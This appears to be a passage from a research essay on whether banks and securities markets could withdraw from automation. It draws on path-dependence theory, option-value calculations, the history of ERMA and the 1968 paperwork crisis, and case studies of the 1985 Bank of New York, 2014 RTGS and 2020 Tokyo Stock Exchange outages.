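The model also describes a choice between two technologies, so it is mainly a theory of replacement, but it can apply to withdrawal if B stands for doing the work by hand. Paper has increasing returns too, because a bank that sends paper payment instructions needs couriers to carry them and clerks at other banks to read them. The last bank to keep its clerks would have no one to exchange paper with, however skilled those clerks were.

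### Was there anything better to choose?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, accept that early choices persist but deny that persistence alone shows that anything has gone wrong. If a bank picks one of two equally good software packages and keeps it for thirty years because switching would be a nuisance, nobody has lost anything. If it picks the package that looks better at the time and the other turns out to be better, the bank may regret its choice, but it made the best one it could with what it knew. Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if people passed over a better alternative that they could have recognized and achieved, and if its benefits exceed all the costs of moving to it, including the cost of running the policy that brings it about.

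They argue that such cases are rare, because a better alternative is a chance for somebody to make money. They criticize a table from Arthur's 1989 article, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten further adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, so everyone chooses A. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34.

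Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if somebody owned B, the owner would pay people to start using it. With the table's numbers, this could be cheap. The first user needs a payment of 6 to choose B, each later user needs slightly less, and after twenty users B is worth as much as A. The payments total about 63. If 100 people eventually use B and each gets 14 more than A would have given them, they gain about 1,400 in total, and the owner can charge for some of that. Even without an owner, users who expect B to become popular may choose it from the start, as buyers of early compact disc players did.

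They also dispute the best-known historical examples. Economists often cite the QWERTY keyboard as an inferior design that survived because everyone had learned it. Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from August Dvorak himself, who also supervised the US Navy study in its favor as a naval officer. In home video, Betamax had a two-year head start, yet buyers quickly left it for VHS, whose longer tapes could hold a film or a football game. Professional broadcasters, who cared more about editing than length, settled on the Beta format. The two groups could use different standards because they seldom exchanged tapes.

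These examples weaken the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technology, but they all concern replacing one technology with another, and they don't show that leaving a technology is easy. A bank's software could be the best available and still be ruinous to remove. Liebowitz and Margolis would see no failure in that, since the bank had no better alternative. Weizenbaum was worried about exactly this situation, because he asked whether the bank could leave, not whether it should want to.

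Their argument is also weaker where nobody can sell the alternative. They say they are less confident about law and government, which have no direct equivalent of the entrepreneur who gets rich from a better product. Securities settlement resembles government in this respect. A start-up could sell lenders a better scoring model, but it could hardly persuade brokers, one at a time, to settle their trades outside the Depository Trust Company.

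### What it is worth to be able to go back

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how to value the ability to reverse a decision. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, and showed that someone who expects to learn more about the consequences has a reason to wait. The OECD describes this quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is a chance to learn more. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the argument with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's similar theory of business investment.

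Suppose a lender can adopt a scoring model that earns it $20 million now. In a second period, the model will either earn another $100 million or lose $120 million, with equal probability. The lender will learn which before that period begins, whether or not it has adopted the model. The table shows its choices in millions of dollars, ignoring interest, where *k* is the exit cost.

| Choice | Now | If the news is good | If the news is bad | Expected value |
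|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for good | 20 | 100 | −120 | 10 |
| Wait, and adopt only if the news is good | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Adopt, and leave if the news is bad | 20 | 100 | −*k* | 70 − *k*/2 |

If the lender ignored the news, it would compare 10 for adopting with 0 for never adopting, and adopt. But waiting for the news is worth 50, so it should wait. The difference of 50 between waiting with news and waiting without it is the quasi-option value. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) defines a broader waiting value, which compares the best plan that uses the news with the best plan that doesn't. In this example it is 50 − 10, or 40.

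The third row shows what a way back is worth. Compared with waiting, adopting now earns an extra 20 for certain but carries an even chance of having to pay the exit cost, *k*. Adopting now is therefore better only if *k*/2 is less than 20, so *k* must be below 40. Adopting is worth 60 at an exit cost of 20, but only 20 at an exit cost of 100. Above 120, the lender would rather keep a bad model than pay to leave it, so the first row applies again.

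This at least partly answers Croy's question about how much to spend on reversibility. Suppose leaving the automated system would cost the lender 100 if it had dismissed its underwriters, but only 20 if it had kept a small team that still practised underwriting. Keeping the team raises the value of adopting the system from 20 to 60. The lender could get 50 by waiting, so it should pay at most 10 for the team. If it has to decide now or never, the alternative is to adopt without the team, which is worth 20, so it should pay up to 40.

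Collingridge would reply that nobody knows the probabilities in advance, and the lender's even odds are an assumption. The calculation also treats the exit cost as fixed, but it grows as the system becomes entrenched. Suppose it starts at 10 and rises by 10 a year. If the lender learns after two years that adopting was a mistake, leaving costs 30 and adopting was worth 55, which is still better than waiting. If it learns after five years, leaving costs 60 and adopting was worth only 40. The result therefore depends on the exit cost when the lender discovers its mistake, which for a mortgage lender may take many years.

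### When adopting is the only way to learn

So far the lender has received the news without using the model, perhaps by watching other lenders. If it can learn only by using the model itself, waiting loses its advantage, because the lender will know no more next year than it does now. Adopting next year without news would be worth −10, so the lender would never adopt, and waiting is worth 0. Adopting now is better than waiting even if the lender can never leave, since that is worth 10. If it can leave, adopting now is worth 70 − *k*/2, which is also more than zero at any exit cost *k* the lender would pay.

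Economists noticed this problem with the original argument in the 1980s. As Attanasi and Montesano recount, several showed that if development is the only source of information, it is best to develop at least a small part of a natural area. In one version of the theory, any development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano think it is more realistic to assume that a larger development is more likely to be informative. For example, drilling deeper gives a better chance of finding out whether there is oil.

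Both possibilities suggest a trial. The lender could use the model permanently for a tenth of its applications, which brings in 2 now. If the trial always reveals whether the model is good, the lender expands a good model and gains 100. If the model is bad, the lender bears a tenth of the full loss, or 12. At even odds, the trial is worth 2 + 50 − 6 = 46, compared with 10 for adopting the model fully and permanently.

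If the trial has a 50% chance of revealing the truth, its value falls to 23.5, because half the time the lender learns nothing and leaves the trial as it is. If the chance is below 20%, the trial is worth less than adopting the model fully.

A lender could probably learn a good deal from a small trial about how well a model predicts defaults, but much less about what happens when every lender uses the same model and refuses the same people. A trading firm has a similar difficulty, since testing an algorithm with small orders doesn't show how the market will react to large ones. Trials are least likely to reveal the effects that appear only when the technology is used everywhere, which is also when Collingridge would expect change to be most expensive.

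### Closed to each firm, open to the market

All these calculations treat the exit cost as belonging to one institution. In high-frequency trading, much of it comes from competitors.

A market maker may be offering to sell shares at $10.01 when news arrives that makes them worth $10.05. If its software reacts in a millisecond, it withdraws the offer in time. If a person has to withdraw it, a faster firm buys 1,000 shares at the old price first and makes $40 at the slow firm's expense. The slow firm could protect itself by always asking for a higher price, but customers' orders would then go to its rivals.

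Suppose ten similar firms share $100 million a year from making markets, and fast systems cost each of them $4 million. Each firm keeps $6 million if all are fast and $10 million if all are slow, because the total they share is the same. But one slow firm among nine fast ones might earn $1 million, and one fast firm among nine slow ones might earn $26 million after paying for its system. As long as faster firms take business from slower ones at every mix in between, each firm does better by staying fast, whatever the others do. So none will slow down alone, even though all ten would prefer a slow market.

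Escaping this trap would take more enforcement than escaping Arthur's. Arthur uses the example of an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Persuading individual drivers to change sides would fail. But if the government moved everyone on the same morning, nobody would want to move back, so the new arrangement would need little enforcement. With an agreement to trade slowly, somebody would have to keep checking that firms complied, because every firm would gain by secretly breaking it.

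The option-value calculation also changes when firms withdraw together. Suppose a firm that abandons its algorithm pays $20 million to reorganize and loses $60 million of business to faster rivals. Its exit cost is $80 million, and with the gains and losses in the lender's example, adopting the algorithm was worth $30 million. If a rule makes every firm withdraw at once, the firm no longer loses business to rivals, so its exit cost falls to $20 million and the value of adopting rises to $60 million. A technology can therefore be a sensible experiment if the whole market can abandon it together, even when adopting it would be reckless for a firm that might have to leave alone.

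Long-term investors such as pension funds largely escape this trap. Liebowitz and Margolis's reply to Arthur applies here too. If investors would be better off in a slower market, an exchange could profit by offering one, and no government would need to force the others to follow. Whether enough traders would move there is an empirical question, and market makers would go only if the investors did.

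It is also unclear how large "the market" has to be. If the same shares trade on a dozen exchanges, one exchange that bans fast trading may lose orders to the other eleven, just as a single firm would lose them to its rivals. A country could cover all its own exchanges with one rule and still lose business to exchanges abroad. A larger group can withdraw more easily, but it is harder to assemble, and each member still has a reason not to take part.

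## How banks and exchanges came to depend on computers

Firms can agree to give up a technology together only if they have another way to do the work or are willing to leave it undone. Weizenbaum thought banks had another way when they bought their first computers, but that the computers arrived "just in time" to spare them from trying it. Historical records provide a partial test of this claim. They show the order of events, the reasons managers gave and, on Wall Street, some of the alternatives that firms tried, but not how the same bank or broker would have fared without its computer.

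### Posting checks by hand

Americans wrote 4 billion checks in 1943. *BANKING*, a TIME article from around 1960, forecast 14 billion for that year. Banks had to deduct each check from a customer's account. *ERMA Can Do It!* (Spicer, 2023) describes how clerks recorded deposits and withdrawals by hand and worked out balances on mechanical adding machines. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts an hour, or about 2,000 a day.

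Bank of America was the largest bank in the world in 1950, and its checking accounts were growing by 23,000 a month. According to SRI's *Banking automation*, its branches had to close by 2 p.m. so staff could finish the day's posting. A branch with 40 employees had at least seven full-time clerical workers, most of them women aged 18 to 24 (Tedium, 2021). *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and McKenney, 1993) reports that banks also struggled to keep these employees.

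### How ERMA worked

S. Clark Beise, a vice president of the bank, asked IBM and Burroughs for a machine, but neither was interested. In 1950 he turned to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). The bank filed its accounts alphabetically, so each new customer meant reshuffling the list. Blank checks carried no identification, and anyone could use them. SRI first persuaded the bank to number its accounts and print the numbers on the checks, so that new accounts went at the end of the list. Clerks could have used numbered accounts without a computer, which fits Weizenbaum's remark that managers preparing for a computer often found improvements that didn't require one.

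A machine still had to read the numbers. SRI considered optical bar codes, but cancellation stamps and stray marks interfered with them, and people couldn't read them. Ken Eldredge, who ran one of SRI's laboratories, instead designed magnetic-ink numerals that both machines and people could read.

An operator added the dollar amount to each check in the same ink. The machines then sorted the checks, deducted them from the accounts and printed the customers' statements. Each day ERMA also printed every account's balance, a list of the busiest accounts and a list of overdrafts. TIME reported that ERMA rejected the overdrafts, so it made a simple decision in addition to its main work of bookkeeping.

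In his interview at the *GE Computer Department Reunion* (1994), Weizenbaum recalled doubting that anyone could build the check sorter. Punched cards were stiff and all one size, but a check might have spent a week in someone's pocket. When a prototype arrived, the president of General Electric crumpled a check, stepped on it and put it back in the pile, and it went through the machine.

General Electric had won the contract to manufacture ERMA, but it could reuse little of SRI's prototype, so it designed a new computer with transistors and stored programs. Bank of America received the first one in 1959 and another 32 over the next two years. By 1966, twelve regional centers served all but 21 of its 900 branches and handled more than 750 million checks a year.

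The historian Pantelidou's *ERMA* gives the system's speed as 550 accounts a minute, or 33,000 an hour, which is about 135 times as fast as a bookkeeper. But SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* says ERMA was processing 50,000 accounts a day when it went into service, only 25 times a bookkeeper's daily output. The figure of 550 a minute is presumably a top speed that the machine did not sustain all day.

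Pantelidou says the system replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, or about 76 for each of the 33 machines. This is more than 25, possibly because bookkeepers did other work besides posting or because later machines handled more accounts.

### Did the bank have another choice?

Beise told TIME, "I knew we could never get enough people to do the paper work". He said this would have been true even if the bank could have afforded their rising wages.

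The numbers make this look less certain. The national check figures imply growth of nearly 8% a year. At that rate, a bank with 2,500 bookkeepers would have needed about 190 more each year if they worked no faster. If a third of the staff left every year, the bank would also have had to replace more than 800 people. Keeping bookkeepers may therefore have been harder than keeping up with growth, though better pay might have helped with both.

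Beise estimated that automation saved 30% of the cost of handling checks, so handling them by hand cost about 43% more. A bank might have borne the extra cost for some years, although wages would have risen further if every bank had competed for the same clerks.

The bank might also have limited the number of checks by charging more for each one or turning away small accounts. Neither SRI nor Spicer considers this. Both present automation as the only way the industry could keep up, though SRI has an obvious reason to see it that way because it invented ERMA. Limits would have gone against the bank's purpose, since its founder had set out to serve immigrants and small businesses that other banks neglected.

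Weizenbaum suggested that banks might have decentralized. The Bank of America's bookkeeping was already decentralized in one sense, because its bookkeepers worked in the branches until ERMA moved their work into regional centers. Splitting the bank into local banks might have created more work, since a check from one branch's customer to another's would have had to pass between two banks.

Pantelidou's account supports Weizenbaum on a different point, his claim that the computer preserved an existing kind of bank. She says the workload of a statewide network had effectively stopped the bank from opening more branches, and that ERMA allowed it to expand again, with 238 new ones. But the computer also let the bank grow to a size that would have been much harder to run by hand, so an alternative that might have worked in 1955 would not necessarily have worked by 1966.

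The bank gave up its manual fallback in stages. At first it kept bookkeepers to check ERMA's work, but it removed them within about two years. Clerks could still read the magnetic numerals, and the daily printout gave them a balance to start from, so for a while the bank could have resumed posting by hand if it had been able to rehire the bookkeepers.

As other banks automated, going back to hand posting became less attractive. The American Bankers Association approved the magnetic numerals for all its members, and TIME expected the Federal Reserve to press banks to use them. Each bank that printed the numerals on its checks saved other banks some work, an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model. A bank that went back would still have received checks designed for machines, and would have given up the savings from automation.

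### Wall Street's paperwork crisis

Eight years after ERMA went into service, most New York brokers still relied on clerks because they could lay them off when trading fell, but would have to keep paying for an idle computer. Wells (2000) explains in *Certificates and Computers* that a mainframe could cost $1 million, and that trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had never grown three years in a row between the 1880s and the 1960s.

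Then trading more than doubled, from 5 million shares a day in 1965 to over 12 million in 1968. A study for the exchange had predicted 10 million by 1975, but trading reached that level in 1967.

The exchange floors coped fairly well with the extra orders, but processing the trades afterwards was difficult because ownership of a share still depended on a paper certificate. The seller had to hand over a signed and notarized certificate, and the buyer then sent it to a transfer agent, usually a bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. Certificates for more than 100 shares were rare, so someone who bought 500 shares usually received five certificates. Brokers kept one set of books for cash and another for securities, and the two had to agree every day. A single purchase or sale could take up to 68 steps.

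A seller's broker had five days to deliver the certificate, and a trade that missed the deadline was called a "fail". NYSE members had $2.67 billion of fails in April 1968 and $4.12 billion that December. One broker's delays spread to others, because a firm couldn't deliver shares it had not received. According to *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, other firms' problems slowed even the firms that had already automated.

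Brokers first tried hiring about 6,000 more clerks over eighteen months, which brought the total to 28,000 in May 1968, but the exchange estimated that they needed another 9,000. Clerks worked ten- and twelve-hour days, up to seven days a week, and at one crowded firm some had to work standing up. Turnover reached 50% a year. The new recruits made mistakes that other clerks had to find and correct.

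Processing trades by hand seems to have become less efficient as trading grew. Clerical and administrative costs at NYSE firms rose from less than $600 million in 1966 to more than $1 billion in 1968, an increase of at least two-thirds. NYSE trading grew by only about 54% over the same period, based on yearly volumes in the clearing corporation's history, though trading elsewhere grew faster and explains some of the difference.

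The exchanges also tried shortening trading hours. In August 1967 they began closing 90 minutes early on some days, and from June to December 1968 they closed every Wednesday. An official quoted in the clearing corporation's history recalled that this merely "push[ed] the volume into the remaining trading days and hours". Fails kept rising, although those more than a month old fell from $837 million in July to $620 million in December.

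Closing on Wednesdays did not limit how many orders investors placed on the other four days, so the closings were a poor test of whether the market could have managed with less trading. The NYSE came closer to limiting trading when it restricted brokers with bad backlogs, in some cases capping the business they could accept. By June 1968 it had penalized 47 firms in various ways. Better-run brokers resented the Wednesday closings, and in January 1969 the exchanges resumed five-day trading even though the SEC had asked them not to.

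### Computers made it worse before they made it better

By late 1968 most firms had decided to automate. Wells says they saw no other solution. NYSE members' yearly spending on computer systems rose from $28.5 million in 1966 to $100 million in 1969. But computers could not correct records that were already wrong, and many firms installed programs before testing them properly.

The Bank of America had kept its bookkeepers while it checked ERMA, but many brokers stopped keeping records by hand as soon as they began using computers, and some dismissed their senior clerks. The new systems nearly always failed at first, which left gaps in the books. McDonnell & Co. spent $3 million on a system that didn't work. By late 1968 the firm had 4,500 errors in customer accounts and held $9 million of securities whose owners it couldn't identify.

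More than 100 NYSE member firms, about a sixth of the total, disappeared through mergers or liquidations in 1969 and 1970. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* counts 160 and attributes them to a fall in share prices that followed the paperwork crisis. Wells mainly blames the paperwork, because it had left firms unable to control their costs when trading and prices fell.

The president of the NYSE estimated that record-keeping problems accounted for 90% of what the exchange had spent liquidating ten of the firms. The estimate supports Wells on those ten, but it doesn't separate the damage done by clerks from that done by computers. At Goodbody & Co., one of the largest brokers, a computer fault had hidden $7.5 million in liabilities.

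Part of the eventual solution was to change how people owned shares. The NYSE had begun planning the Central Certificate Service in 1964. Like today's Depository Trust Company, it would transfer shares between brokers by changing entries in its books. Clerks could in principle have made those entries on paper, so the idea resembles what Weizenbaum called a social invention. In practice the service relied on several large computers and also needed changes to state laws that required physical certificates.

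The Central Certificate Service opened in February 1969, stopped accepting new deposits the next month because of faults, and did not fully resume until August. By 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75%. The Depository Trust Company replaced it in 1973, according to Financial History (2025).

Fails dropped to $1.84 billion by the end of 1969, when the service had barely begun. Share volume across all the exchanges fell 7% that year, and brokers had more clerks, more computers and stricter rules about late deliveries, so the drop doesn't show which mattered most. March 1971 is better evidence for automation, because fails declined slightly even though it was the busiest month the NYSE had ever had.

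Wells's conclusion that only computers could handle the new level of trading seems too strong for 1968. The exchange's estimate implies that brokers needed about a third more clerks than they had, a serious shortage but not an insurmountable one. They might have paid clerks better, issued larger certificates or accepted less business. Later growth in trading did far more to rule out a return to paper.

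### How many clerks would today's trading need?

Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026) puts average US trading across all venues at 16.38 billion shares a day in August 2026. That is about 1,400 times the NYSE's daily volume in 1968, but the ratio overstates the growth because the 1968 figure excludes trading on other venues.

In May 1968, brokers had 28,000 clerks and needed 9,000 more, so a rough estimate of the clerks needed can start from 37,000. That spring, TIME's *Wall Street* reported 14 million shares a day on the NYSE and 7.5 million on the smaller American Stock Exchange. The same clerks also processed over-the-counter trades, which dealers made by telephone. Nobody counted these exactly, but Wells thinks their volume probably rivaled the American Stock Exchange's, so the last row of the table assumes another 7.5 million shares a day.

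| Trading included in the 1968 figure | Shares a day, 1968 | Clerks per million shares | Clerks for 16.38 billion shares a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE only | 14 million | 2,640 | 43 million |
| Both exchanges | 21.5 million | 1,720 | 28 million |
| Both exchanges and over-the-counter | 29 million | 1,280 | 21 million |

So the old methods would need between 20 and 45 million clerks. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) reports 23.3 billion shares a day in June, a busier month. That volume would raise every estimate by about 42%.

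These figures assume that clerical work grows in proportion to the number of shares. It depends more on the number of trades and certificates, so the estimate is too low if people now trade in smaller lots than they did in 1968. The estimate also leaves out the bank employees who issued new certificates. On the other hand, the 1968 methods were slow, with each clerk across both exchanges processing fewer than six lots of 100 shares a day. If clerks could cut all their work by the 75% that the Central Certificate Service achieved for certificates, the middle estimate would fall to about 7 million.

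Automation is also partly responsible for today's trading volume. Wells says computers cost the same whether busy or idle, so brokers that owned them had a strong incentive to find more transactions. By the late 1990s, volume was fifty to a hundred times what it had been thirty years earlier. Today's total also includes high-frequency trading, which would end if its software were withdrawn.

At the middle rate, a large but imaginable workforce of 500,000 clerks could process about 290 million shares a day. That is less than 2% of present volume, but more than twenty times the NYSE's daily volume in 1968. Whether it would be enough depends on how much of today's trading investors would miss.

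### From loan officers to scores

Lending had no comparable crisis. Computers at ERMA's San Francisco center scanned 349,300 real estate and installment loans and sent reminders to borrowers who were behind. This bookkeeping also produced a large set of past loans in a common format with a record of who paid, which credit scoring needs. Pantelidou says that knowledge of customers, which had once depended on a personal relationship with a local banker, became available throughout the bank.

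Credit scoring later took over much of what loan officers had judged for themselves. A lender can make this change gradually, so there may be no date on which the alternative disappeared, but the old method can still become harder to revive. A loan officer in a small town might have known an applicant's employer and family, but a lender that accepts applications from strangers across the country doesn't have that knowledge. Without scoring, its underwriters would have to judge applicants from documents, which is possible but different from the work that scoring replaced.

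### From the trading floor to the screen

In open-outcry trading, people stood on an exchange floor and shouted bids and offers. The New York Stock Exchange still had a trading floor in 2020, when it temporarily closed it, but the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) lost an entire market to a rival that traded on screens.

In 1988 LIFFE introduced a futures contract on the Bund, the German government's long-term bond. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and banks use Bund futures to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Within a year the Bund future was LIFFE's biggest contract. In November 1990 the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), a new electronic exchange in Frankfurt, launched an almost identical contract. Traders prefer a market where many others already trade, so LIFFE began with a large advantage,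 but over about eight years all the trading moved to Frankfurt.

*How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) considered four explanations. DTB's lower fees might have attracted traders who cared less about liquidity, and their arrival could then have drawn in others. Some firms might have preferred DTB's other products. German firms might have faced political pressure to trade in Frankfurt. Or DTB might have been easier to join from abroad.

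To compare these explanations, Cantillon and Yin tracked every member of either exchange between 1990 and 1999 and modeled which exchanges each firm chose to belong to every month. They found that access mattered most. At first, a firm needed an office in Germany to trade on DTB and one in London to trade on LIFFE. As European and American regulators relaxed their rules, firms could connect to DTB's screens from other countries, but they still needed somebody in London to trade on LIFFE's floor. Most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE.

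The results were preliminary, and Cantillon and Yin warned that their estimates of how much liquidity mattered changed with the details of the model. Their data also showed which exchanges firms joined, but not how much each firm traded. Still, the results offer a more specific reason for the floor's defeat than that computers were generally better. Even with screens, a bank in Paris could trade in Frankfurt only after regulators allowed it.

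LIFFE also had an electronic system, introduced in 1989, but used it only outside the floor's trading hours. LIFFE's members owned the exchange, and some were individuals who traded for themselves, so they may have had more reason to protect the floor than DTB's founders did.

The case shows that a market can leave a dominant exchange, even one with the advantage of liquidity, but not that it could return to a floor as easily. Many of DTB's members had joined because they could trade without sending anyone to the exchange. These firms had never traded on a floor. If DTB had replaced its screens with one, they would have had to open an office in Frankfurt, pay a broker to trade for them or stop trading there.

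## What happened when systems failed and people had to take over

Banks and exchanges seldom choose to run without their software, but outages sometimes force them to. These outages show what people can do by hand over hours or days, but not what a bank could manage with years to prepare. During them, people often took over less of the work than the phrase "manual processing" suggests, and spent much of the time waiting, borrowing money, or carrying data from one computer to another.

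### A bank that borrowed $23.6 billion overnight

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in Treasury securities, the US government's bonds, for the main Wall Street brokers. If the bank received $10 million of bonds from a seller over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve automatically took $10 million out of the bank's account to pay for them. The bank got the money back when it sent the bonds on to the buyer over the same system, so it was often briefly overdrawn during the day.

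*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes how this arrangement broke down on November 21. The bank's newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions. The bank had reached that volume the day before, and the failure damaged its database. The bank kept receiving bonds but couldn't tell the Federal Reserve where to send them, so money kept leaving its account and almost none came back. The overdraft passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was close to $30 billion by 8:30 p.m.

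A manual fallback needs readable records as much as it needs staff, so more clerks would not have solved the problem. They would have needed to know which buyer was due which bonds, and the bank kept that information in the damaged database. With that information, about 330 clerks could have processed 32,000 transactions in an eight-hour shift if each took five minutes, and a large bank might conceivably find that many people in an emergency.

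The Federal Reserve instead kept Fedwire open until after 2 a.m. so that the bank could deliver as many bonds as possible and borrow in the market. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion, or 150% of the bank's total assets, against the customers' bonds and the bank's own property. The bank had also miscalculated its position, which left it overdrawn by another $1 billion.

The next morning the bank ran up a further $2 billion overdraft, and the Federal Reserve stopped accepting securities transfers for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. Some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer securities among themselves. The bank fixed its software later that day and repaid the loan.

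Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress that computer systems were an integral part of the payments mechanism because the scale and speed of transactions "permit no other approach". Volcker (1985) added that nobody could easily close a key clearing operation in the middle of a day without harming other firms, and the 90-minute stoppage supports this. His first claim is about the volume of trading in 1985 and does not show whether a smaller market could have used another approach.

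The bank bore much of the direct cost. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’*, it paid $5 million in interest on the loan. It also had to finance about $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them.

That may have been too small a penalty to make a bank pay for a good fallback. Suppose a backup costs $2 million a year and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen once a decade. If the failure costs the bank $5 million, the backup saves an average of $500,000 a year, so the bank won't buy it. If the bank would lose $100 million without an emergency loan, the backup saves $10 million a year and is worth buying. Ennis and Price make this argument without the numbers, and add that brokers who expect a rescue have less reason to choose a reliable clearing bank. Volcker suggested charging a penalty rate for large loans that banks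 needed because of their own computer problems. In May 1986, the Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) addressed such loans.

### Nine hours without large payments

At the Bank of England in 2014, people took over only a part of the work, which they had chosen and practised in advance.

The Bank's Real-Time Gross Settlement system (RTGS) moves money between the accounts that other banks hold at the Bank. It settles CHAPS payments, the large sterling transfers that companies use to pay one another and house buyers use to complete a purchase. Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), which the Bank's directors commissioned, traced the failure to a weekend change in the list of CHAPS members. Staff had added one bank and deleted another, which they considered routine. But deletions were uncommon, and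 this one triggered unnoticed faults in code added over the previous two years.

Staff detected the problem at 06:02, two minutes after the system opened. At 08:24 they turned to a manual procedure for sterling payments into CLS, a system that settles currency trades between banks around the world. They put these payments first to protect financial stability and because some Asian markets were about to close. All the payments went through, though about an hour and a half late for two of those markets, and CLS later had to sort out some duplicates.

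Other CHAPS payments waited until the computer system was running again. RTGS began a phased restart soon after 14:15, and the Bank kept it open until 20:00 instead of the usual 16:20. By 18:00 it had settled about 99% of the payments that banks had submitted, and by 20:00 it had settled all 142,759 of them, worth £289.3 billion. If none had settled earlier in the day, RTGS processed about 630 a minute between the restart and 18:00. Matching that rate by hand would have required about 630 clerks working without a break, if each payment took a minute.

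The Bank could catch up because the system came back with plenty of spare capacity. After a permanent withdrawal, clerks who fell behind in the morning would have no computer to clear the queue in the afternoon.

House buyers were among those who waited. In a Law Society survey of solicitors, 18% of responses reported a purchase that completed at the usual time, while 30% reported one that didn't complete until the next day or later. Only 157 people responded, and those who had suffered a delay were probably more likely to do so. Land Registry data also suggest delays, with 1,589 home sales settling that day compared with about 2,340 on an average Monday, though banks said the housing market was fairly quiet.

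By March 2015 the Bank had paid nine compensation claims, totalling £4,056.89. This understates the harm, because few people claim for a day of worry, and solicitors and their clients bore much of the inconvenience themselves.

The Bank also had an automated backup, called MIRS, but chose not to use it. Staff believed that switching to MIRS would take as long as repairing RTGS. They also feared that they couldn't switch back until the weekend, and that until then they would have fewer functions and less protection against another fault. Nobody had tested a midweek return to RTGS, and the doubt about switching back made MIRS much less useful as a backup. Deloitte agreed with the decision to repair RTGS, but noted that using MIRS early in the day might have spared some of the house buyers.

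Some of this supports Weizenbaum's 1972 argument. RTGS was 18 years old, programmers had kept adding to it, and functional errors became more frequent from 2013, when they added a major new function. Even the work to connect MIRS had introduced faults. But the staff understood the system well enough to find the problem and correct it within a day, and Deloitte credited their knowledge and experience. They lost time because nobody had written a procedure for checking the accounts after this kind of failure.

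Earlier success may partly explain the lack of preparation. RTGS had run without interruption for five years, and Deloitte thought the rarity of failures probably explained why the people who operated it had been left to supervise themselves. The Bank of England aims for 99.95% availability. If RTGS is open for about ten hours each working day, that target allows roughly 1.3 hours of outage a year, so this failure lasted almost as long as the total outage allowed over seven years. Age alone doesn't explain such breakdowns. T2, the euro area's equivalent, which the European Central Bank runs with the national central banks, was less than two years old when it failed for much of a day in February 2025.

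### Why Tokyo stayed closed after the repair

On October 1, 2020, engineers at the Tokyo Stock Exchange restored their storage system 26 minutes after the market should have opened, but the exchange still lost the entire day's trading. Four independent directors of Japan Exchange Group, which owns the exchange, investigated, and the group's *Investigation Report* (2020) explains what went wrong.

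The exchange's trading system, arrowhead, used two storage devices so that one could take over if the other failed. At 07:04 a memory card in the first device failed. The second should have taken over within 30 seconds, but an incorrect setting prevented the switch. The setting followed an outdated manual from the supplier, Fujitsu.

Staff then discovered that their normal controls for stopping trading and the emergency control all relied on the same storage. Arrowhead had been accepting orders since 08:00. Staff could only cut the network connection to the brokers, which they did at 08:54. Arrowhead kept matching the orders it already held, and the exchange had to declare those trades invalid.

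That left two ways to reopen. If staff reconnected arrowhead without restarting it, it would send brokers notices of trades that the exchange had just cancelled. Restarting it first would erase the cancelled trades, but also all the morning's orders. The brokers' own systems would still list those orders as sent, and the brokers would have to find a way to resend them.

The exchange asked brokers whether they could. Those that said yes were all foreign securities firms and accounted for no more than about 38% of trading by value, below the 50% that the exchange's contingency plan called for. The online brokers it consulted, which served many small investors, said no. A company that supplied software to many medium-sized brokers didn't know, because it had never tested this. After a meeting at 11:00, the exchange's president, Koichiro Miyahara, closed the market for the day.

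The hours after 09:26 were therefore lost mainly to a coordination problem. Each broker needed its own way to recover, and the exchange couldn't supply one that morning. Resuming without most Japanese investors would also have let one group of traders set the prices for everyone. Miyahara had less than two hours after the repair to deal with the coordination problem. An exchange planning to withdraw its automated systems would face the same problem on a larger scale, but it could spend years rehearsing with its members.

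In 2012 the exchange refused new orders during an outage, and brokers asked it to accept them next time, so it usually took orders during later suspensions. The directors thought the October 1 outage would probably have done less damage if the exchange had refused orders that morning.

Trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange had been fully electronic since 1999, and people did none of its normal matching by hand during the 2020 outage. The Daily Star's *Tokyo Stock Exchange paralysed by hardware glitch in worst-ever outage* describes investors trying in vain to buy back shares after the first US presidential debate. The exchange's *TSE Trading halt due to system glitch (Third report)* (2020) told traders that the group's Osaka exchange was operating normally. But Osaka's share trading had moved to Tokyo's arrowhead system years earlier, so this was little help to anyone who wanted to sell shares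 in a Japanese company. Investors bore the consequences of the lost trading day, and Miyahara resigned over it.

### Other exchanges, and orders that vanished

American investors had an easier time when a technical fault stopped the New York Stock Exchange for more than three hours in July 2015. The same shares also traded on other exchanges, so order routers sent orders there and trading continued. Because other matching engines handled those orders, the outage provides almost no evidence about how a manual fallback would work. If every exchange had stopped at once, investors would have been in the same position as those in Tokyo.

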